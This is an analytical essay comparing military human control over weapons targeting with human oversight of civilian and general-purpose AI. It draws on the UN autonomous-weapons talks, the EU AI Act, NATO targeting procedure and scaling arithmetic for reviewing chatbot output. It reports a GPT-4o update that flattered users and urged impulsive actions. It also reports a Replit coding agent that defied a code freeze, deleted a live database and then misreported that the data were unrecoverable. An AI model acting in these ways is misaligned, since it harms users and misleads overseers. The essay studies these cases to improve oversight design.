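# Human oversight of weapons targeting and of general-purpose AI: where the comparison fails and what carries over

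## Human control over weapons and human oversight of civilian AI

Human oversight covers any arrangement by which people monitor, limit, correct or stop an AI system. Two groups have worked on such arrangements, mostly separately. Diplomats, officers and military lawyers have debated for more than a decade about weapons that can select and attack targets on their own, and about which of those tasks must remain with a person. Meanwhile, civilian regulators, above all in the European Union, have written oversight rules for AI in fields such as hiring, credit and policing, where a wrong output can seriously harm someone.

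Ideas now pass between the fields of human control over weapons and human oversight of civilian AI. When the UN's expert group on autonomous weapons held its last session in Geneva, in September 2026, two non-governmental organisations ran a side event on how to put "human judgment and control" into practice, drawing on the EU's AI Act and South Korea's framework law on AI, according to the meeting page of the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2026). Applying military ideas to civilian AI is also appealing, because the military side has spent longer on what a person in charge of a dangerous machine must know, decide and answer for. It is hardest to judge whether those ideas apply to general-purpose AI, meaning a model, or a product built on one, that can do many different tasks and has no single intended use, such as a chatbot. An AI agent is a general-purpose system that also takes actions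 through tools, such as sending email or changing files.

### Autonomous weapons and the US directive

Targeting is the military process of choosing, checking, approving and attacking a target, then assessing the result. Once a person activates an autonomous weapon system, it identifies, selects and attacks targets without a person carrying out those steps. The person who activated it may therefore not know precisely what it will strike, or when and where, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Many military drones are not autonomous weapons, because a distant pilot still makes the decisions about force, and some autonomous weapons use no AI. Software that proposes or ranks targets but leaves the formal decision to a person is not an autonomous weapon either, and is usually called a decision-support system.

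The US Department of Defense arguably made the first official reference to human control in this field in 2012, in Directive 3000.09, according to *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020), a comparison of American rules for weapons and for road vehicles. In January 2023 the department replaced the directive with a new version under the same number, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), which a 2026 order has since marked for rewriting. The 2023 version kept the central sentence almost word for word, requiring designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

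That sentence does not require a person to approve each strike, and the directive does not ban autonomous weapons. Its glossary does not define "appropriate levels", which leaves room for the amount of judgment to vary with the weapon and the mission. The glossary is much more precise about types of weapon. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. A homing missile fired at a chosen aircraft is a typical example. An autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without further intervention after activation. Some autonomous weapons are "operator-supervised", meaning an operator can intervene to end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group but a model of tank does not, so a weapon that searches for any tank of that model is autonomous,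 even if the category is narrow.

The department applies the general requirement mostly before anyone fires a weapon. Weapons must pass realistic tests. Their controls must be readily understandable to trained operators, show the system's status and come with clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, although the deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Some defensive systems are exempt from this review, including operator-supervised weapons that intercept sudden or massed attacks on a staffed base or crewed ship.

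American officials deliberately chose the word "judgment" over "control". Firlej and Taeihagh report that they regard "control" as misleading and too restrictive, because it can suggest a mere tool that depends on constant human input. The US delegation to the UN talks gave the example of an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve whatever strikes the weapon recommends. This operator might control every aspect of the machine while exercising little, if any, judgment. The delegation added that people can exercise judgment through automation, by deciding beforehand what the machine may do. The example of the operator is a reason to doubt, in civilian life as well as in war, that a person who clicks "approve" is thereby overseeing something.

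### The UN talks and their results in 2026

The directive governs one country's forces. The international debate takes place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts or bans weapons that cause excessive injury or have indiscriminate effects. Its protocols cover weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The treaty's members assigned the subject to a group of governmental experts, which decides by consensus, so a single government can block a text.

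"Human judgement and control" became the phrase used by the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) for what people must keep when autonomous weapons are used. The group's working draft of December 2025, *Rolling text* (2025), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and stressed that nothing was agreed until everything was agreed. A later draft, of July 2026, gave the phrase more content. Bonnie Docherty listed its components in Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement to the group on 1 September. The draft required a responsible chain of command to oversee the weapon, so that a person could assess whether its use was lawful. It also set limits on the operation, allowed only humans to change the weapon's targets and mission parameters, and required that people be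 able to deactivate it. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross, which acts as guardian of the law of armed conflict, urged governments to keep this level of detail.

In the group's final week the chair reversed the order of the phrase, to "control and human judgement". Delegations debated the change for a long afternoon, according to an automatic and unofficial transcript (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). Israel's delegate said the old order could lead readers to infer ongoing human control over the weapon while it operates, whereas people can also exercise judgement through design, mission planning and the decision to activate. The British delegate argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls a state needs, and that the essential element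 is human judgement in applying the law. Greece, Panama and Canada preferred the original wording but accepted the new one, Canada on condition that the text kept the role of people in deciding how much control a situation requires.

Singapore objected most strongly on practical grounds to other delegations' proposal that people keep the capacity to give effect to their judgement throughout a system's operation. Its delegate said that incoming threats reach an air defence site in seconds, too fast for anyone to intervene meaningfully. The Red Cross delegate did not dispute the general point. The delegate said that international humanitarian law, which limits whom and what armed forces may attack and how, does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself, but does require people to control its effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. People must therefore be able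 to anticipate, direct and limit those effects. Delegations that disagreed about much else had thus moved some way from the idea that a person must watch the machine at every moment. A civilian regulator who borrows the phrase "human control" with that idea in mind is relying on a view that many military experts no longer defend.

The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, summarised the report a week later at a preparatory meeting, which is recorded in an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The report characterises lethal autonomous weapons and affirms that humanitarian law applies to them. It requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with that law, and specifies how people exercise both. It also includes measures on responsibility, accountability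 and reducing risk over the life of a weapon. According to an AFP report in The Express Tribune, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), 128 countries backed the text.

States made concessions to reach agreement. Austria's delegate told the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. This is a reason to treat the earlier drafts only as evidence of what states discussed. According to the United Nations transcript of 4 September, Türkiye joined on the understanding that "control and human judgement" sets no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law and does not require constant direct control. Russia's delegate said the following week that each state should choose its own forms and methods of control.

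One part of the group's work is firmer than these reservations suggest. Before the adoption, the chair put on record how delegations should read the characterisation of an autonomous weapon. The test is what the weapon can do, regardless of its designer's purpose. If the personnel planning or carrying out an attack have picked out a particular formation, that counts as a specific group of targets. If they have given the weapon a class of targets and the weapon determines which objects within it to attack, the weapon falls under the characterisation. This distinction is very close to the one in the American glossary, which also depends on whether a person or the machine chose which object to hit.

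The treaty's members considered the report at their Seventh Review Conference in November 2026. They gave a group of governmental experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The conference president told reporters that some delegations had refused the word "negotiate", and the members settled on "develop". Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reported that most countries wanted a binding agreement but the United States and Russia opposed one. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument remained open. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Existing humanitarian law still binds states, but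 no treaty rule yet sets requirements for human judgement and control over autonomous weapons specifically.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The most developed oversight rule for civilian AI is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which the European Parliament adopted in March 2024. The Act does not cover AI for military purposes, so it does not overlap with the rules above. Its duties vary with risk. It prohibits a few uses, such as social scoring, and allows high-risk systems on the market if they meet a long list of requirements, including human oversight.

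A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that already needs a third-party check under EU product law. It can also be high-risk because it serves one of the uses the Act lists in fields such as critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. The Act divides the work between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses the system in its own work.

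Under Article 14 the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The measures have to suit the system's risks, its degree of autonomy and the context of use, and the provider either builds them in or identifies them for the deployer to carry out. Kowalczewska (2024), in *Human oversight and risk-based approach to artificial intelligence*, sets out what the overseer must be able to do as a result:

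- understand what the system can do, and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output when they have reason to doubt it;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard or override the output;
- stop the system safely.

Article 14 is more specific about high-risk systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as faces. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for police and border work. This is the closest the article comes to the checks that soldiers make before a strike, because it specifies who must check what, and before which action. The other provisions are looser. Critics whom Kowalczewska cites complain that they give providers procedures to follow but little guidance on whether the oversight works, and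 leave providers considerable freedom to decide what triggers it.

No provider or deployer has yet had to comply with any of this, so any claim about how well Article 14 works in practice is still a prediction. The high-risk duties for the listed uses were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus entered into force and postponed them, as *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reported. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

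The Act's article on human oversight mostly does not apply to general-purpose AI. General-purpose models have a separate chapter, which imposes no duty of human oversight. Under Article 53, providers must draw up technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy on copyright and publish a summary of the training content. Under Article 55, providers of the most capable models, those that pose a "systemic risk", must also evaluate the model, assess and mitigate such risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. A provider may choose human review as a way to mitigate a risk, but the chapter does not require it.

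An ordinary chatbot used for small purposes is therefore outside Article 14, whoever uses it. But a company that uses a general-purpose chatbot to sort job applicants can become the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25, with the duties that follow. This boundary covers harm in the listed fields, but it is less effective against diffuse harm, which is spread over so many small uses that no single use looks serious enough to stop.

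### The case for comparing them

Kowalczewska makes the fullest case that the two sets of rules belong together. She argues that both rest on the protection of human dignity, from which it follows that some uses of AI are unacceptable whatever their benefits and that people cannot delegate their responsibility to a machine. She traces the values behind the civilian rules to democracy, the rule of law and human rights, and those behind the military rules to the balance that humanitarian law strikes between humanity and military necessity. Before the AI Act, an EU expert group drew up the principles behind it, with human agency and oversight first, and she finds these principles echoed in the debate about weapons. In 2024 she expected states to agree soon on the substance of rules for military AI but to take longer to settle their legal form. The events of 2026 fit that forecast rather well,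 although Austria's complaint about deleted paragraphs suggests that the agreement on substance was more limited than she had hoped.

The argument gives a regulator good reason to study the military debate. If responsibility cannot pass to a machine, a person must be able to carry it, and both soldiers and civil servants have to work out who that is and what that person needs. But the argument does not show that an arrangement which keeps responsibility with a person in one setting will do so in the other. Kowalczewska herself notes that the military debate puts more emphasis on users, especially commanders, and the AI Act on providers. This difference is one of degree. The American directive opens with a duty on design, much as Article 14 does, and Article 26 of the Act requires deployers to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. However, a commander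 can order the people who use a weapon to stop, while the provider of a chatbot has no such authority over its customers.

Her description of the AI Act as a law on "general purpose" AI can also mislead readers about its scope. She seems to mean civilian AI at large, and the oversight provisions she discusses are those for high-risk systems. Her parallel is strongest for something like a hiring tool, which has a defined task, an organisation responsible for its use and a person whose job is to check it. She leaves open whether the parallel extends to a chatbot with millions of users.

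Firlej and Taeihagh had earlier looked for a middle ground in two American policies that point in opposite directions. The Department of Defense kept requiring human judgment while it pursued more automation. In AV 3.0, its 2018 framework for automated vehicles, the Department of Transportation stopped assuming that a vehicle needs a human driver, although some states still insisted on one, for instance as a safety driver. They explain both policies by distinguishing direct from indirect control. Direct control concerns how far the machine depends on a person, for example whether an operator can override it. Indirect control concerns how much people can trust the machine's performance, and they build that trust through design rules, verification and testing.

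The distinction helps explain how officials can allow driverless cars without giving up all control, since testing can replace part of the control a driver would have exercised. The evidence is limited, because Firlej and Taeihagh studied public documents from 2012 to 2018 to learn how officials understand human control, and did not assess whether the rules work. Indirect control is also easier for road vehicles than for general-purpose AI. A car has one job, and engineers can specify fairly exactly what counts as doing it badly, which is much harder for a system that both writes contracts and comforts bereaved people.

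So the comparison has to go rule by rule, and for each military rule a civilian regulator has four things to settle:

1. What does the rule achieve? The demand for human judgment over the use of force, for instance, is meant to ensure that a person has weighed the likely effects of an attack before it happens.
2. What conditions does it rely on? Someone has to be in charge, with enough information and time to weigh those effects and a standard to weigh them against.
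3. Do those conditions hold in civilian use? A recruiter who reviews a shortlist may meet most of them, and a teenager alone with a chatbot may meet none.
4. What could replace a missing condition? Where no person can judge each use, a provider's tests before release might do some of the work, or a limit on what the system can do at all.

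## What is overseen: single strikes and everyday use

Oversight of targeting deals with individual decisions about whether to attack a particular object with a particular weapon in the circumstances of the day. Planners know what they are deciding before any harm occurs, and they have a procedure for making the decision. Most chatbot use involves neither a decision identified in advance nor a procedure for making it.

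Armed forces use deliberate targeting to prepare attacks on targets they already know about, and dynamic targeting for targets that turn up too late for the planned cycle. Deliberate strikes give people the most time to check, so human oversight is strongest there.

### A deliberate strike, step by step

The US manual on targeting, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), divides the process into six phases, which can overlap and repeat. NATO uses a very similar cycle, which Merel Ekelhof described in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (2018) after attending targeting courses and exercises and talking to more than fifty practitioners. Her shorter piece for the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, *Autonomous weapons* (2018), follows an F-16 pilot with orders to bomb a military compound. Staff will usually have worked on such a target for a long time before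 the pilot hears of it.

The process starts with an objective. In NATO, representatives of the member states set the political aims of a campaign and approve broad sets of targets, such as air defences or supply depots. The commander turns these into military tasks and issues guidance on priorities, the criteria for identifying a target, what forces may do to it and who may approve which attacks. Planners also decide at this point how they will measure success. A target that serves none of the objectives should drop out later.

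Analysts then look for targets that would serve them. They study an enemy capability as a system, such as an air defence network with its radars, missile sites, fuel and crews, which can take many months. Once they identify the compound as a possible target, they open an electronic folder for it under its own code. The folder holds intelligence, planning data and legal information.

Two checks follow. In vetting, intelligence staff check whether the compound does for the enemy what the analysts think it does. In validation, staff ask whether an attack would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement. According to Ekelhof, they also consider whether the target is politically or culturally sensitive and what would happen if it were left alone. A validated target goes on one of two lists, depending on whether special restrictions apply. Hospitals,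 schools, embassies and other protected places go on a separate no-strike list. Commanders of the air, land, sea and special forces nominate targets for attack, and their staffs merge the nominations into one draft in order of priority.

Planners next choose a weapon and work out how much of it they need. Trained and certified staff estimate the harm the strike is likely to do to nearby civilians and civilian property. The commander takes the estimate into account but, under American doctrine, may not decide on the number alone. If the expected harm exceeds a level set for the region, the case goes up to the defence secretary or the president.

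The commander then approves the list, with or without changes, or rejects it. In NATO, a board of legal, political and operational advisers discusses the targets. A NATO commander can also suspend a target, for instance because the intelligence is too weak. Orders go to the attacking unit only after approval. The unit plans the mission in detail, checks the target's identity again and confirms that the earlier decisions still hold. It can still change or cancel the attack.

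After the attack, staff assess whether the weapon hit, whether it had the intended effect and whether they need to attack again. The results feed into the next round of planning. Assessment is often the weakest step. Ekelhof notes that harm to civilians may not be visible from the air and that finding it can require people on the ground.

### What a strike offers an overseer

Four things make it possible to oversee a strike under this procedure. The target is named and has a folder that anyone with access can question. Staff can stop the process before harm is done, whether at vetting, at validation, at the board or in the air. The strike is irreversible, which justifies spending months on a decision that a crew carries out in seconds. Finally, the process leaves a record from which an investigator can later work out who believed what, and on what evidence.

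Even in war these conditions do not always hold. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* requires a legal assessment before any engagement and warns that calling something a target does not make it lawful to attack. But its procedures do not apply to close combat or limit self-defence, and in those situations no board meets and nobody has a target folder.

Autonomous weapons are designed to attack without a person naming the specific target. In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the International Committee of the Red Cross, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) trace the core problem to the fact that the environment, rather than the user, triggers each attack. They would compensate by limiting the weapon's use and surroundings and by supervising it. The lack of a named target has so far mattered less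 than it might have because, as Sari (2026) points out, forces have mainly used such weapons against missiles and aircraft in places where civilians are mostly absent. In *NATO's Targeting Process*, Roorda (2015) concluded that states could lawfully use autonomous weapons in many situations if they followed steps like NATO's and people still decided when and how to use the weapons.

### How much weight the last approval carries

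Ekelhof's pilot, at the end of this process, does very little of the looking and deciding that the phrase "human in the loop" suggests. The night is overcast, with heavy rain, and the bombs steer themselves by GPS. The pilot receives a description of the compound, its coordinates and the estimate of collateral damage, then loads the coordinates and flies to within range. Because staff have already approved the target and rate the risk to civilians as low, the pilot may not need to ask for permission again. The bomb's computer suggests when to release, and the pilot presses the switch, probably without ever seeing the compound. The pilot does not gather intelligence or analyse the law at any stage.

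Ekelhof concludes from this that control over targeting is distributed among analysts, lawyers, planners and commanders, who exercise it at different times. Many of the choices that matter have no direct link to a weapon. For example, staff may select and approve a target before anyone has considered which weapon to use. She reports an estimate that intelligence work makes up 85 to 90% of targeting, though she does not vouch for the figure. If she is right, software that filters or labels what analysts see can shape a strike as much as autonomy in the weapon does, and perhaps more.

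Her evidence is good on how Western officers understand their own process but thinner on how that process performs under strain. The Dutch defence and foreign ministries commissioned the research and had an interest in the answer. She also picked a case in which the pilot has unusually little to do, and she acknowledges that a pilot may play a very different part against a target that appears during the flight. Still, a single routine mission is enough to show that the last human act can be lawful and competent without involving much judgement.

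Lena Trabucco, a scholar of AI and international law, looks for human control at still earlier stages. Writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, she points to the developers who set the limits of a weapon's behaviour and the planners who decide whether to use it in a given area at all. She also gives a reason to distrust the final step, which is that people may respond differently to a display that reports a 95% probability that a target is an enemy than to one that stresses the 5% probability that it is not. She is rightly careful not to claim that all the stages together amount to meaningful control, because when a decision is spread over many people, each may rely on a check that someone else was supposed to have made.

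In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in August 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts suggested that enemy fighters were closing on his patrol. His snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, they fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos still argues that a person must make the lethal decision in ground combat, because machines cannot judge intent amid chaos. He concedes that software which flagged contradictions between the reports might have changed the outcome. This is one case, from a kind of fighting that the deliberate process does not cover, but it suggests that a person who approves fire because all the reports agree adds little protection against an error those reports share.

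Public concern centres on the strike itself. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses of AI. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country, and support fell as automation increased. Respondents were therefore more comfortable with software that advises on a strike than with a weapon that carries one out alone. That preference is a reasonable moral intuition about who should kill, but it is a less reliable guide to where decisions go wrong, because the software's advice may have determined the decision before anyone is asked to approve it.

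The final approval still matters because the crew are the last people who can notice that a bus has parked outside the compound since the planners looked. A regulator should treat that approval as a valuable chance to stop an action, and expect most of the thinking to have happened earlier.

### Everyday use and diffuse harm

People ask chatbots for recipes, covering letters, explanations of rashes or company late at night. Nearly all the answers are harmless, and many are useful. When harm does occur, it is often diffuse and comes from repetition: mediocre medical advice that many people follow, steady flattery, a habit of confiding in a machine instead of friends, or a slight slant in answers about an election.

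*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) surveys military systems from logistics software to drone swarms and argues that an objection to one kind of AI does not always apply to another. The same is true of remedies, especially when they are carried over from weapons to chatbots. An ordinary conversation has no named target, because nobody has picked out a person who may come to harm. There is usually no moment just before the harm either, and one flattering answer can be corrected by the next. The record may be a complete transcript, but nobody has a reason to open that transcript rather than any of a billion others.

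In one well-documented case, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 25 April 2025. Users noticed that it praised and agreed with them excessively, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The company's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. Its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), acknowledged that besides flattering users, the update had validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Results from pre-release tests and a small user trial had looked good, and OpenAI released the update even though some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests that decided the release specifically measured sycophancy.

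A reviewer reading these conversations one at a time would have struggled to decide which one to stop. Praising a weak business plan is a small fault, common among friends. The larger fault was the pattern across conversations. OpenAI gave no count of people harmed.

The release of the update, by contrast, was a single decision, made at a known time by people who had a record that included the testers' doubts, and it affected everyone who used the default model. It was the part of the episode best suited to human approval or refusal. OpenAI could also withdraw the update, although it could not undo what users had already done on the model's advice.

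The second case concerns dependence and distress. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published in October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The company claimed 800 million weekly users that month, so each share comes to about 1.2 million people. The signs of attachment appeared in only about 0.03% of messages, or roughly one in 3,300.

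These are a company's figures about its own product, and the company warned that such conversations are so rare that they are hard to detect and measure. The figures describe the condition of users but do not show that the chatbot caused it, since lonely people may talk to chatbots more. They do establish that the problem involves a very small share of messages but a very large number of people.

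### The arithmetic of checking everything

Suppose a regulator required a person to check every output of a general-purpose AI, as a commander approves every deliberate strike. *DevDay 2026 Recap* (OpenAI, September 2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 1.2 billion. Even if each user sent only one message a week and a reviewer could check each answer in 20 seconds, the checking would take about 6.7 million hours a week, which is the work of about 167,000 full-time reviewers at 40 hours each. If users sent ten messages a week, it would take about 1.7 million reviewers.

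Suppose that in any week, one user in 100,000 comes to serious harm through the chatbot. This rate is invented, since nobody has a reliable one. It would mean 12,000 people harmed a week, which is alarming for a single product, yet a reviewer picking conversations at random would rarely come across one of these cases.

If a share *p* of conversations is harmful, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, that must equal 5%, so *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*). If *p* is 1 in 100,000, *n* is about 300,000. The table shows how much review time this and some other ways of checking would take, at 20 seconds a conversation.

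| What people check each week | Conversations | Hours | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every conversation | 1.2 billion | 6.7 million | 167,000 |
| A sample expected to contain 100 harmful cases | 10 million | 56,000 | 1,400 |
| Only those that software flags, if it flags 1 in 1,000 | 1.2 million | 6,700 | 167 |
| A sample with a 95% chance of containing one harmful case | 300,000 | 1,700 | 42 |

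Forty-two people could review a large enough sample to learn that a problem exists, and 1,400 could estimate its rate to within about a fifth either way. But the provider would only learn about the harm. Even the larger sample would include just 100 of the 12,000 people harmed that week, and the reviewers would read about them afterwards.

Having software read every conversation and pass on the suspicious ones seems the best compromise, and a large company could easily employ enough reviewers, but most of the flags would be false because harm is rare. If the software catches every harmful conversation and wrongly flags only one in 1,000 harmless ones, reviewers still receive about 1.2 million false alarms alongside 12,000 real cases, so about 99 in every 100 flags are false. It is doubtful how well people can stay attentive through work like that.

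All of these calculations also depend on a harmful conversation being recognizable as harmful. If the harm builds up over forty friendly chats, a reviewer who has 20 seconds to read a single exchange will pass all forty, and a larger sample of single exchanges will not help. Someone would have to look at a user's history over weeks, which takes far more time and intrudes much more on privacy.

Armed forces have met a smaller version of the same problem. Ekelhof reports that hundreds of young service members watched live video from American drones but could process only 10 to 15% of the data. A single feed needed at least three technicians. The Pentagon responded with Project Maven, a programme to have software do part of the watching. American doctrine also limits vetting, the check on whether a target is what analysts think it is. The Joint Chiefs of Staff make it optional and advise against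 requiring it for all targets, because universal vetting would strain the intelligence agencies and draw effort away from the risky cases. Even in targeting, where a mistake can kill, the military concentrates its scrutiny, so a civilian rule requiring human review of every chatbot answer would be stricter, in this respect, than the practice it was meant to copy.

### Agents and the return of the single act

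AI agents take actions as well as write text, and those actions meet the conditions that make a single strike possible to oversee. An agent that pays an invoice, deletes a folder, signs a contract or emails a customer list acts on a definite object at a definite time. Somebody could refuse the payment before it leaves the account, even if the interval is brief, and the software can log what the agent did.

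An incident in July 2025 shows all of these, including the absence of a person. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was trying out a coding agent from Replit and had ordered a freeze on changes. The agent nevertheless deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, as Fortune (2025) reported in *AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*. It then produced a message wrongly stating that the data could not be recovered, but Lemkin restored them.

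His freeze worked rather like an entry on a no-strike list that nothing enforced, because it was only an instruction, which the agent could disregard. If designers build an approval requirement outside the agent's reach, the command cannot run until a person agrees to it. In this case, a single approval request would probably have been enough.

The data were restored, which shows that whether an act is irreversible depends partly on the system around it. A deletion is final only if nobody kept a copy, and a bank can hold a payment for a day. An agent's own report is therefore poor evidence of what can be undone. A regulator could ask providers first to make acts reversible wherever that is easy, and to keep human approval for the rest. People would then have fewer acts to review and could review them properly.

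Irreversibility alone is still too broad a test for human review, since a sent email can't be taken back but most emails don't need a second reader. The stakes have to count as well, and targeting offers a usable model, in which a strike goes to a higher authority when the expected harm passes a set level. A bank could do the same with the size of a payment. It would also need a limit on the running total, because an agent's many small payments, each below the threshold, can add up to the same harm as one large payment that would need approval.

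### What the strike teaches, and where it misleads

The lesson that carries over from weapons to civilian AI is that a person should approve irreversible acts with serious consequences. This depends on the features of the act, whichever machine performs it, so it applies to a wire transfer for much the same reasons as to a bomb. But as Ekelhof's pilot warns, an approver who sees only what the system has prepared is mostly confirming work done by other people or the machine, and the approval is about as useful as the information behind it.

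The comparison with weapons targeting is misleading if it suggests that a human should approve every AI output as a decision. The 167,000 reviewers would cost too much, and the approach would still fail with cheaper labour because most answers contain no decision. When a user acts on an answer, by stopping a medicine or leaving a job, the irreversible act is the user's own. It takes place outside the provider's product, and few adults would want a stranger to approve it first.

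For diffuse harm, the better comparison is with the early stages of targeting, when the commander sets objectives and decides what forces may do to which kinds of target. An AI provider makes similarly broad choices when it decides what to reward in training, which tests a model must pass and whether to release an update to hundreds of millions of people. Those choices are few enough for people to examine at length. OpenAI knew of its testers' doubts before it released the update in April 2025, and stopping the release then would have done more than any number of reviewers reading the conversations that followed.

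## What the overseer checks against: the laws of war and civilian law

Anyone who approves a strike, a loan refusal or a chatbot's reply needs a standard to judge it by. For a commander, international humanitarian law sets three tests for every attack. A civilian reviewer has to look through several laws written for other purposes, and for some uses of a chatbot none of them provides a standard.

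### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

The main text is Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. Article 48 contains the test of distinction, which requires armed forces to always tell civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct their operations only against military objectives. Article 51 adds that civilians lose this protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. It also bans attacks with weapons that cannot be aimed at a specific military target.

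An object's status can change within hours. Under Article 52, it is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite advantage at the time. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use. Unlike a tank, which remains a military objective by nature, the bus's status depends on its use, so a reviewer working from yesterday's images could approve an attack on commuters.

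The proportionality rule appears in Articles 51 and 57. An attack is unlawful if the attacker can expect it to cause civilian deaths, injuries or damage that would be "excessive" compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated", so both the harm and the advantage are forecasts.

The precautions in Article 57 require those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, and to choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm. They must call the attack off if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. They must also warn civilians if circumstances permit and, if several targets offer a similar advantage, pick the one that endangers civilians least. Many governments take "feasible" to mean practicable in the circumstances, so a force with ten hours and a drone must do more than one with ten seconds.

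All these duties fall on people. The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS states that humanitarian law binds states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not machines". Software can estimate the harm, but a person still has to apply the test.

### One proportionality judgement

Suppose a commander's staff find about 60 rockets in a warehouse at the edge of a town. Intercepted messages suggest that enemy crews will fire them the next night at a river crossing that the commander's brigade must use. A family of five lives next door, and ten people work in a garage across the road. Drone video shows that the family usually sleeps elsewhere, and the staff estimate a 20% chance that they are home at 3 a.m. A large bomb would kill everyone in the house. A smaller one would still destroy the warehouse, and each person in the house would have a one in four chance of dying.

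At noon, with everyone at home or at work, the large bomb would kill the family and perhaps half the garage workers, ten civilians in total. At 3 a.m., the expected deaths are 0.2 × 5 = 1 with the same bomb and 0.2 × 5 × 0.25 = 0.25 with the smaller one. The smaller bomb at night would destroy the same rockets, so if the commander has one available, the duty to minimise harm already rules out the other two options.

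The commander must still decide whether the remaining risk is excessive. An average of 0.25 deaths describes that risk poorly, because the house will be empty in 80% of cases and a family will be asleep there in the other 20%. If each person's chances are independent, the probability that at least one civilian dies is 0.2 × (1 − 0.75⁵), or about 15%. Most commanders would probably accept that risk to protect a brigade. If the warehouse held only tents, the same risk could well be excessive, because the advantage would be much smaller.

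The treaty does not specify how much harm to civilians is acceptable in order to destroy rockets. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia conceded that a human rights lawyer and an experienced commander would be unlikely to give the same relative weight to military advantage and civilian harm.

If the commander orders the smaller bomb for 3 a.m. and it kills eleven displaced people who moved into the warehouse cellar that evening, their deaths do not by themselves make the attack unlawful. In its 2003 judgment on Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo, the tribunal's test was what a "reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's position could have expected, making reasonable use of the information available. If nothing pointed to people in the cellar,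 the commander meets that test. If a drone had filmed families carrying mattresses inside and nobody watched the video, the commander probably failed the duty to verify. Likewise, an order to bomb at noon would have been unlawful if the ten expected deaths were excessive, even if the garage happened to be shut and the family away that day.

A civilian regulator could adopt this rule on hindsight almost unchanged. It would judge reviewers by how careful they were, whatever the outcome. For the GPT-4o update of April 2025, it would ask what OpenAI should have concluded from its testers' doubts before the release, however much harm followed. The rule works only if someone has kept a record of what the decision-makers knew.

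### Authorising harm and preventing it

The calculation leaves out the deaths of the soldiers guarding the rockets, because combatants are lawful targets even when asleep or in retreat, unless they surrender or are out of the fight through wounds, sickness or capture. Within these limits, humanitarian law permits people to kill on purpose, and the military overseer's job includes authorising it. The overseer can therefore do harm either by wrongly approving an attack, which may kill the family next door, or by wrongly refusing one, which may leave 60 rockets pointing at the river crossing.

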